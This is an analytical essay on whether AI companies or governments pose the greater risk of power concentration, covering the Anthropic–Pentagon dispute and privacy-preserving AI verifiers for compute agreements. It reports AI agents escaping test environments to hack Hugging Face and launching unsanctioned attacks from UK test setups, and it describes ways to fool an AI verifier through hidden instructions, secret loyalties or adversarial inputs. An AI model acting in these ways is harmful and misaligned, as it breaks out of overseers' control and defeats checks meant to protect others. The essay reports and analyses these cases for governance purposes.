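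The law professor Kristen Eichensehr studied an earlier version of this problem in her 2019 article *Digital Switzerlands*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had proposed that technology companies should become a trusted and neutral "digital Switzerland", defending customers everywhere and helping no government attack them. Eichensehr found two claims in this idea, that the companies are on a par with governments rather than subordinate to them and that they are in some sense neutral. She warned that a company trying to stay neutral might do nothing when a government attacked its users.

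The AI companies fit the first claim only abroad. Anthropic can shut out a Russian spy or publicly accuse Emirati officials, and neither government can easily stop it. Anthropic has much less freedom in the US. The policy writer Anton Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that the US administration stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing at one point and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. The Swiss government wouldn't have to accept such instructions from Washington.

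Neutrality describes these companies even less well. Anthropic refuses customers in some countries regardless of what they want to do, and OpenAI gave the US government early access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. These choices may be wise, since an American company might reasonably prefer to help its own country's defenders first, and full neutrality would mean giving the same tools to Russian and Chinese agencies. But a hospital in a country with poor relations with the United States can't rely on such a company as it might rely on a neutral protector. That country's government could reasonably suspect that American agencies would learn about flaws in its software before it did.

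Eichensehr's warning about passivity seems less relevant to the foreign cases, where the companies have been quite active. It applies better to possible misuse by their own government, where a company could avoid a damaging conflict by not looking very hard for evidence of misuse.

### When the companies' own agents break in

An AI company acting as a security agency would also have to control its own AI agents, and AI companies have had trouble doing this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Nobody had told them to do this. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, describes the break-in as one of several unauthorized hacks by OpenAI's models that summer. Leicht writes that Anthropic's systems have also launched cyberattacks from inside the test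 environments of the UK's AI Security Institute.

These incidents show a gap in restricted release. Glasswing and Daybreak control which outsiders can use a dangerous model, but the company has to run the model itself before giving anyone else access. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but this is only partly reassuring because those safeguards evidently weren't protecting outsiders from its research systems.

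OpenAI responded by immediately pausing its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and it restored these uses gradually. It also paused some training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until August 28. A company that hid such problems or carried on despite them would deserve much less trust.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, giving its models extremely hard hacking tasks and checking whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Even at the lower rate, a million similar runs would include about 700 violations.

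The UK institute's tests were less encouraging, since Astra sometimes went ahead with an unsanctioned attack. The two organizations tested different situations, so neither result refutes the other. But someone who saw only OpenAI's test might have concluded that the problem was gone.

Outside investigators could therefore do a lot of good. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined what went wrong at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Leicht welcomes this and would like third parties to have the power to demand evidence, as American investigators do after a plane crash. Without that power, outside investigators depend on what the company agrees to show them.

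## Is the greater danger from companies or from governments?

A government could give investigators the power to demand evidence from AI companies. It could also tell the companies whom to serve, take over their systems or close them down. People who fear a company with too much power therefore tend to want the government to step in, but this increases the danger from the government. People who fear the government would rather keep the systems in private hands, which increases the danger from companies.

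In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he would give up the technology to the government. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes his reply that one government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, which he thought would take years to arrange. Amodei has an obvious interest in keeping his company, but he may still be right about the danger.

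### Companies have the systems but no mandate

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, who answers to a board, which usually answers to shareholders. The company also understands its systems much better than outsiders do, and it can hide them. Satellites can count another country's warships, but a data center running a dangerous model looks much like any other. A government might learn that a company had such a model only after the company used it.

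Control of the hardware is also concentrated. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

A company has become a sovereign power before. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* compares SpaceX to the East India Company, a British trading firm that acquired an army, waged wars, collected taxes and governed territory in India. The British government took over only in 1858, about a century after the company conquered Bengal. A government that could stop a company may still let it carry on for a long time, especially if the people it harms live elsewhere.

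An AI company wouldn't have to govern so openly. An 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest benefits wins. Most people go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments and influence what everyone else believes.

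Every AI company operates in a country whose government can cut off electricity to its data centers, arrest its executives, and freeze its bank accounts. A company planning to take power would have to overcome a state that was already strong, or keep it from noticing until it was too late. Exclusive access to much better AI might make this possible, but the company's position looks weak without it.

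### Governments already have the force

A head of government starts with an army, a police force and a tax authority that most people are used to obeying, and can also order a company to hand over its AI. A company has no lawful way to take over an army. Citizens also can't easily switch governments the way unhappy customers may be able to switch AI companies.

Governments have had to rely on human soldiers and officials, and this has restrained them. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball cites David Hume's observation that rulers have only popular opinion to support them. Stead and Hobbs similarly point out that heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that company leaders have needed their boards and senior executives. Loyal AI could free both kinds of leader from this dependence. But even a chief executive who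 no longer needed his board would still have to deal with the police, whom a president already commands.

Whether companies or governments are the greater danger depends on which government is meant. A person might sensibly trust the US Congress more than OpenAI, but still prefer OpenAI to a president who ignored Congress. The usual argument for trusting democratic governments over companies is that they have courts, legislatures and elections, and companies have nothing comparable. This is a good argument in a country whose institutions work, provided they can keep up with the technology. It doesn't hold for people living under an autocracy, or for foreigners, who can't vote in American elections however much American AI affects them.

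### Estimates from November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates the probabilities of the main ways that AI could put a tiny group in control. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Someone using the name nonplus published it on November 26, 2026, in Forethought's newsletter and on the forum LessWrong.

This figure is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and developers solving alignment. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of both would put the overall probability of these scenarios at only about 9%. The definition is also narrow enough to exclude a ruling committee of thirty, which most people would find almost as alarming.

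Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest scenarios, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by a company leader alone add up to about 8%. The author rates these routes lower mainly because a company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

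The author reached these numbers by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Dividing a question into smaller ones helps readers see which assumption they disagree with, but the inputs are still guesses. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a takeover requires three steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened. The takeover then has a 12.5% chance. Raising each guess to 60% makes it nearly 22%. You couldn't tell from existing evidence which guess was better, because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence or a government's response to one. The author acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

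The comparison between companies and governments also depends on how one counts routes that involve both. A president working with an AI company is counted under heads of government, but he couldn't succeed without the company. The share of the risk that requires a cooperative company might be much higher than 8%.

The argument for rating companies the lesser danger seems sound as long as the government can see what is happening. It is less reassuring if AI research accelerates so much that a company goes from being a useful supplier to being unstoppable in a few months, because a legislature might take that long to arrange hearings.

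### A president and a company together

If a company's leader and the president form an alliance, each can remove the other's main obstacle. The company's leader no longer has to worry about the government, and the president gets systems that his officials couldn't build. The president could protect the company from competitors and regulators. In return, the company could train its systems to put his orders above the law, or give him better AI than the courts and Congress have.

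Outsiders might not notice a plot between a government and an AI company, because governments routinely buy from private companies and the classified parts of an ordinary contract for defensive AI would be just as hard to inspect. Friendly relations between presidents and rich businessmen aren't proof of a plot either. In December 2026 David Rothkopf, a former official in the Clinton administration, warned that Trump risked concentrating power in the hands of technology billionaires. He cited favorable regulatory decisions for two of Elon Musk's companies, including one that allowed SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites for computing in orbit. IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026) points out that neither decision proves that the companies received improper treatment or that Trump intervened.

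The partners would also have reason to distrust each other. The president could seize the company once he had what he wanted, and the company could secretly train its systems to obey its own leader instead of him. This distrust might prevent an alliance or break it up, but it wouldn't necessarily help the public, because whoever won could end up controlling both the army and the AI.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

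In 2026, a leading AI company and its government had a dispute that provides some of the best available evidence about which of them is stronger today.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. It was also the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

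In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion for the dates that follow. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Hegseth and Trump announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using them in their work for the department.

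The department argues that an army has to know its equipment will work. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. Since Anthropic could enforce its contract by training the model, the department worried that a defense system using Claude might fail to act in an emergency. Under Secretary Emil Michael later celebrated that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

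Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for its views, had misused a national security law and had bypassed the normal process for canceling a contract. The company had stated its restrictions openly, so its case was very different from that of a foreign supplier hiding a flaw in a computer chip.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the government relied on two laws. One defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this didn't cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith, and set aside the designation under that law. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for the company's "arrogance" in criticizing it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon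 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

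Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*), supported the request. They wrote that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and produced the reasons afterwards, and that companies would stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a ban. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

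On November 18 the administration asked the full court not to rehear the case, saying it raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force in the meantime.

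The department had a legitimate complaint. Soldiers may die if a system refuses an order mid-battle, and voters never chose Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But the department could have bought from another company. It went further and restricted what its contractors could use, which gives every other AI company a reason to be more agreeable next time.

The limits also covered surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the uses that would most help a president trying to escape other people's control. A promise to use AI only lawfully may not offer much protection if Davidson is right that robot soldiers obedient to the president might already be legal. Congress could write its own limits on both uses, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have to decide.

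The dispute supports nonplus's view that a government can usually prevail over a company, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company were far ahead of its competitors. Anthropic had close competitors, so the department could do without Claude. Even so, the former officials pointed to the department's continued interest in Claude Mythos as a sign that the exclusion had a downside. If no other company had been able to offer anything similar, Hegseth might have had to give in.

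### Supervision without ownership

Four days after the appeals court's decision, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed Anthropic among the signatories. The accord recommends internal controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the companies' own boards are in charge of the audits and that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties.

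His criticism seems fair if the main danger is from companies, because they still judge themselves. Someone more worried about the president might be glad that the accord gives him no new legal powers. But an informal agreement can still give him influence if companies depend on his goodwill for contracts and permits, and Congress will have trouble supervising a relationship that exists mostly in conversations.

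Testing by a government agency is a more promising form of supervision. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small agency in the Commerce Department that has since been renamed, access to major new models before their release. This allowed the agency to look for dangerous capabilities without owning the models or running the companies. Christiano was head of safety there until 2026, according to Wiblin's introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, so at least some of the people involved have known the subject well.

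But testing before release doesn't reveal much about models that a company uses only internally, which matter most if the company is trying to get far ahead. And if the government can delay a model, as Leicht says it did with GPT-5.6, it can also favor friendly companies. Published standards and a right of appeal would make such favoritism harder, but a private request from the White House includes neither.

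### One national project or several competitors

Some people think the government will, or should, go much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no startup could handle superintelligence and predicted that the US would have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. If nationalization happens, he expects the executive branch to have a lot of control over when models are released and what they are trained to value.

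A single project could be more secure. Christiano thinks the leading companies protect their models badly, and an intelligence agency has more experience keeping out foreign spies. The government could also concentrate its best security staff in one place instead of spreading them across four or five companies. But a spy who got into the single project could steal everything at once.

The better argument for a merger is that it would give developers more time for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, asked an audience of about a hundred people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, how far ahead the leading company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that they typically expected a three-month lead and thought the company would give up only one month of it to slow down and develop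 AI more safely. This was only a show of hands, but a month is very little time to solve a hard alignment problem.

Suppose two American companies are one month apart and the nearest foreign project is nine months behind the leader. The leader can pause for a month before its American competitor passes it. If the two merged, the combined project could pause for up to nine months, or longer if pooling their chips had put it further ahead. Cotra warns that keeping several companies at the same level leaves less room for work on alignment.

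The merged project might not use the time this way, however. A government that saw itself in a race with China could try to extend a nine-month lead to eighteen months. China might also respond to an American national project by spending more on its own. A merger would therefore end the race among American labs but could intensify the one with China, and the people running the project would have to be unusually willing to slow down.

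A secret national project would also remove much of what protects the public from the project's leaders. Today, an engineer who objects to an order can resign and join a competitor. A ministry that suspects its supplier of building a secret loyalty into an AI system can ask another company to examine it. When Anthropic rejected the department's terms, it could take the government to court and explain its reasons to the public. Inside the project, the same refusal might be a disciplinary matter that no outsider heard about. Dividing control of the project among Congress, the courts and several agencies would help, but only if they had people and AI good enough to understand what the project was doing.

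Competition doesn't guarantee safety either. In a study of possible AI futures, the Centre for Future Generations describes scenarios of both centralized and decentralized development and gives each scenario two very different endings.

Governments may be able to get many of the benefits of a merger without one. They could require every company to meet the same security standards and help them do so. They could also make all the companies slow down together, which would give each one time to work on safety without losing its place to the others. Altman has said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements. He added that the companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. These measures would be easier to reverse than a merger. If common rules failed, the government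 could still combine the companies later, but a government with sole control of very powerful AI might never agree to break up its own project.

This is a good reason to keep several projects for as long as common rules can restrain them. It becomes weaker if the rules don't work and an AI takeover is as likely as Christiano fears, because any one of five independent companies could then build a system that escaped everyone's control.

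## Can an AI verifier reveal violations and nothing else?

Shared rules for AI companies or rival countries only work if someone can check that everyone follows them. An inspector with full access to a data center could do this, but would also see customers' private data and might steal the models. Carlsmith feared this kind of surveillance apparatus even though he wanted the restraint it would enforce. An AI verifier might avoid the problem by doing the inspection and telling outsiders only whether the owner broke the rules.

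This is an example of structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) describes it as deciding in advance who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it, then building a system that enforces those decisions. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a suitcase is safe without revealing what is inside.

Most inspections reveal more than they need to. To prove you are old enough to enter a bar, you show a driver's license that also has your name and address on it. You can't cut out the date of birth and show only that, because nobody would believe it. You could show the whole license to a trusted intermediary, who would tell the bar only that you are old enough, but then someone has to watch the intermediary. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

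Structured transparency has five properties. Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, as a postal worker does when delivering a sealed letter. Output privacy prevents anyone from working backwards from the result to the private information. A hospital with two surgeons violates it by publishing their average salary, because each surgeon can then calculate what the other earns. Input verification lets the recipient check where the information came from, as people have long done with signatures. Output verification lets the recipient check that the information was processed correctly, as an auditor does with a company's accounts. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement, for example by requiring two people to agree, just as some safe-deposit boxes open only with two people's keys.

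Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", suggests in *Security without dystopia* (2024) that redacting information, filtering questions and limiting their number could let a government look for bioterrorism or rogue AI without mass surveillance. Countries could also use limited disclosures to reassure one another about their military forces. But these methods don't ensure that a system is used for good purposes. Trask and colleagues point out that someone could analyze people's data with perfect privacy and then use the results to manipulate them.

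### Checking a data center

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any AI system with more than a certain amount of computing power. An American company says its data center only runs existing models for customers. Chinese inspectors want to check this, but the Americans won't let them see the models or the customers' data.

The two sides first have to agree on the rule and on a test for it. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, use the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on an AI model, its exact instructions, the format for entering their numbers, and the only two answers the model may give, "first" and "second". Cryptography can already handle a comparison this simple. An AI model becomes useful when the data are messy, as they are in a data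 center. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to write down, although Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that someone still has to show that a technical limit reduces the danger.

The Americans then have to commit to their records before they know which ones the inspectors will choose. They can do this with hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. Changing even one letter of a file gives a completely different hash. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes attaching devices called network taps to the cables into and out of each group of AI chips. The taps would send hashes of all the traffic to China, while the Americans kept the traffic itself. Later, the inspectors would pick some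 hashes at random, and the Americans would have to produce the matching data.

The inspectors don't need to check many records. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. These numbers are the same for a small data center and a huge one. To test a record, the verifier would repeat the calculation that the Americans say they ran and check whether it gives the same result.

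This happens in a sealed environment. The Chinese need to know that the environment is running the verifier they inspected, and the Americans need to know that their data can't get out. Cloud companies already offer something similar, called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a computer that other software can't read. It produces a signed statement identifying the program inside. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a proof of concept that runs language models in such environments. They found that sealing the environment isn't enough when the model can answer freely, because it may repeat or paraphrase the secrets it has read, so they trained the model not to do this and added a monitor to check its answers.

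But their design requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it doesn't defend against attacks that infer secrets from physical traces such as timing. China is unlikely to trust an American chip. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a chip in a way almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would therefore put at least three small computer clusters in the sealed environment, one trusted by each country and one by a third party. All three would receive the same records, and no result would leave until their results matched. The sealed environment would be inside the American data center, so the Americans wouldn't have to send out their secrets, even encrypted. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues prefer a neutral data center that both countries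 would build and guard.

The verifier then releases one bit, 0 if the company complied and 1 if it didn't. In the prototype from *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), a filter blocks every answer except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". The time an answer takes could also reveal information, so Rowstron suggests making every answer take equally long, for example 20 minutes.

Finally, the sealed environment has to delete its copy of the records. The operators could prove that it has by filling its entire memory with random data and then testing it on randomly chosen parts. It can answer correctly and quickly only if the random data have replaced everything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of machines and hours for their drives. The Americans would still have to keep their own records, or be able to reproduce them, for as long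 as the inspectors might want to check them, so a company might have to keep a great deal of private data about its customers.

Most of the parts exist separately. Programmers use hashes every day, and the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 network taps to record its traffic. But nobody appears to have built the whole system, let alone tested it against a hostile government.

Rowstron's experiments give some idea of how well the AI part might work. He had an AI auditor check whether the code behind 21 computer science papers implemented what each paper described. When he supplied the wrong paper, the auditor answered no every time. With the right paper, it unexpectedly answered no a few times, but those answers seemed correct when he looked into them. These are good results, but the code was public and its authors weren't trying to deceive anyone. Rowstron also simulated the secure hardware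 and sent the code to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so a company using this version would have to trust Google with its secrets.

### Six layers of verification

A government that expected its rival to cheat wouldn't want to depend on one system with so many untested parts. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
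|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip was running | Rivals may not trust the chips |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the owner declared | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Secret orders to break the rules | Loyal or frightened employees may keep quiet |
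| Interviews with employees | Accounts that contradict one another | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites and plans | Other countries can't easily check the claims |

Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. The American company might find a way to fool a network tap, but it would also have to explain its electricity use and keep its engineers quiet. The layers that rely on people are less independent of one another, because a government that can frighten potential whistleblowers can also frighten the people inspectors interview.

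Harack and colleagues think countries couldn't verify detailed rules for data centers today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They estimate that engineers could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in perhaps several months, but that new features inside chips would take years to spread. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, because countries won't want anyone to inspect them. Baker and colleagues also expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers of verification until much more research is done, but say the layers based on people need relatively little preparation. If Christiano is right that the danger could come within three years, verification might have to rely mostly on whistleblowers and spies.

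### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

A country that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads has to prove that the warheads are real without revealing how it built them. In two earlier inspection systems, CIVET and TRIS, a computer analyzed the radiation detector's measurements and showed inspectors only whether the warhead passed. These systems were very similar to the AI verifier that releases one bit, and they had the same problem, because both countries had to trust the computer. Cankaya says arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

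In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads that avoids electronics. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. The inspectors would send neutrons through the object and count how many reached each of many detectors. The pattern of counts would normally reveal the design, so the owner would secretly load each detector with some counts beforehand. If the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000 and a real warhead should add 300 counts at one detector, the owner loads that detector with 700. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, which the inspectors already knew, while a fake produces a different total somewhere.

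The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. The inspectors therefore also test a warhead they have good reason to think is real, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on which warhead. A cheater has a 50% chance of getting away with this once, but less than a 0.1% chance ten times in a row.

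A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model or letting foreign equipment handle its data. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A thousand such proofs would take one chip about nine days, or a hundred chips a little over two hours. This seems feasible for a random sample, but the leading models are much larger. Cankaya treats these proofs as a backup plan until they improve.

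The comparison with warheads slightly overstates what AI verifiers can do. The nuclear test only checks whether two objects match. Repeating a declared calculation is a similar task, but an AI verifier may also have to decide what a calculation was for. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the agreed verifier examined the data and found no violation, but not that the verifier was right.

### A thousand false alarms

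Even a verifier that leaks nothing can expose innocent people by making mistakes. Suppose it checks 1,000,000 computing jobs, 10 of which break the rule. If it catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent jobs, it will flag about 10 violations and about 1,000 innocent jobs on average.

Each alert therefore has only about a 1% chance of being right. A hospital training a model on X-rays might have to show its patients' records to inspectors because the verifier mistook the training for a violation. Cankaya expects a real system to check millions of jobs a day, so there could be a thousand false alerts every day. For even half the alerts to be right, the verifier could flag only about 0.001% of innocent jobs.

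One solution is to check the flagged jobs again before reporting them. Suppose a second test with the same accuracy examines the 1,010 flagged jobs inside the sealed environment. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it will wrongly flag only about one of the 1,000 innocent jobs and still catch 9.8 of the violations on average. People outside would then learn of about 11 jobs, and the average number of missed violations would rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

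But the mistakes probably will be related. If something unusual about the hospital's work caused one AI model to raise a false alarm, it might cause another to do the same. If the second test repeated half of the false alarms, about 500 innocent jobs would still be on the list. It would be better for the second test to use different evidence. For example, if the first test was based on the code, the second could check whether the power use fit the hospital's description of the job. Looking for patterns would also help, because a large training run uses thousands of chips for months and should set off many alerts. People could then examine the few remaining cases.

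Cankaya wants both countries to agree in advance on how much more the owner must disclose at each stage, until they can tell whether the cause was a technical fault or deliberate cheating. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every fault as cheating, but if they were too forgiving, a cheater could blame every violation on a fault. He leaves the details open, and they may be harder to settle than some of the engineering, because the governments would have to trust each other's explanations when they had most reason to be suspicious.

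### What could go wrong

A verifier can't inspect a data center that nobody has told it about. The American company could follow the rule at its declared site and train the banned model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden sites as a separate task that satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help with. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites too. The problem also grows over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a hidden site would need.

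Vague rules cause a different problem. A limit on computing power is precise, but two countries might also want to ban, say, the use of AI for covert propaganda, and people often disagree about what counts as propaganda. Rowstron's experiments suggest that an AI verifier's judgments might also be unstable. He asked three fairly subjective questions about each of 21 sets of code, such as whether an average programmer would consider it good enough for production. When he repeated the audit with the same code but the wrong papers, 18 of the 63 answers changed, even though the questions weren't about the papers. Most of these seemed to be borderline cases, which are the ones two rival governments would argue about.

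Inspectors could also learn too much by asking too many questions. An answer with four possibilities reveals at most two bits, so the 40 questions in one of Rowstron's sessions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too slow for stealing a large AI model, which takes up trillions of bits. But a dishonest inspector could ask about a 256-bit secret key one bit at a time and have all of it by the seventh session. The limit therefore has to cover all sessions together, and it would be safer to agree on the questions in advance. Even then, some important secrets are only one bit long, such as whether a data center does any work for the navy.

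A company could compromise the verifier by hiding an instruction in its files that tells the AI model to ignore violations. Rowstron admits that he can't rule this out. His system keeps a signed record of every file the model reads, so that evidence of the instruction survives. This might deter an ordinary company, because a court could order it to hand over the record. It is much less useful between rival countries, because the inspected party keeps the full record, and no court could force the US or Chinese government to release it.

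The model could also have a secret loyalty that makes it overlook one country's violations. The signed statement from the sealed environment would confirm that the agreed model was running, but not that it was free of such a loyalty. Both countries could test the model thoroughly if they had full access to it. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that access to a model also makes it easier to find inputs that fool it, so a cheater could practice in private. Using several models from different developers would help if the same trick didn't work on all of them. The countries would still have to decide who chooses the models and who acts on their alerts.

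### When proof of compliance reveals weakness

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons. A country has to let its rival see enough to know that it is complying, but the same access can show the rival how to attack it. If detecting violations requires more openness than the country can safely allow, there will be no agreement, even when both sides would benefit from one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War.

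Structured transparency is a promising response because it could let inspectors be just as sure about compliance while learning much less. According to Harack and colleagues, a perfect system for private and verifiable computing would remove the trade-off, though they don't expect any real system to be perfect. I think their claim about a perfect system is too optimistic even in theory, because inspectors would still learn about the site even if an AI verifier hid what the data center computes. Cankaya's design requires constant monitoring of who enters and regular inspections of the equipment. The inspectors would learn where the data center was and probably a good deal about its guards and power supply, all of which would be useful for planning an attack.

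Governments could reduce this risk by keeping AI data centers away from military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. They also suggest research on data centers in shipping containers, which a military could move to secret locations after an inspection. But moving them might make it harder for the other side to be sure it had seen them all.

Sometimes an inspection's result is the dangerous information. If the United States proves that it has no AI system above the agreed limit, China learns that it doesn't have to fear one. This is reassuring if both countries are about equally strong. But a weaker country might prefer to keep its rival uncertain about its capabilities, and could refuse inspections even if it had followed every rule.

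## Who controls the verifier and acts on its findings?

A verifier that leaked nothing and made no mistakes would still enforce whatever rule somebody gave it. For example, a government might ban the use of AI for weapons research and put a verifier in every data center in the country. The verifier would check each computing job in a sealed environment and report only those that break the ban. Most people would be glad to have it, since a terrorist could otherwise rent chips and design a pathogen.

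Two years later, after a riot, the government decides that tools for attacking the police count as weapons. It later explains in guidance that these include software for tracking police vehicles and for keeping messages secret. Protesters use such software to avoid arrest, and journalists use it to protect their sources. The verifier now reports both groups, and it still reveals nothing else about anyone. This privacy helps the government, because outsiders can't see the flagged jobs and so can't tell that few of them involve weapons.

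### Five powers

The government in this example used its power to write the rule. Somebody also has to update the AI model that applies the rule, choose whom to inspect, receive the alerts and impose the penalties. Each of these powers gives its holder another way to target dissenters.

Whoever writes a rule can do a lot of damage by wording it vaguely. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), a study of American local ordinances, measures how much a person's exposure to enforcement depends on officials' choices rather than the person's own conduct. A law scores high when it covers many people and lets officials choose whom to pursue. A ban that covers anyone who keeps messages secret would score near the top, while a ban on designing pathogens would probably score low.

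Whoever updates the model can widen the ban without a legislative vote or any change to the law's wording. For example, the law might forbid only "weapons research", but an updated model could classify a map of police vans as weapons research.

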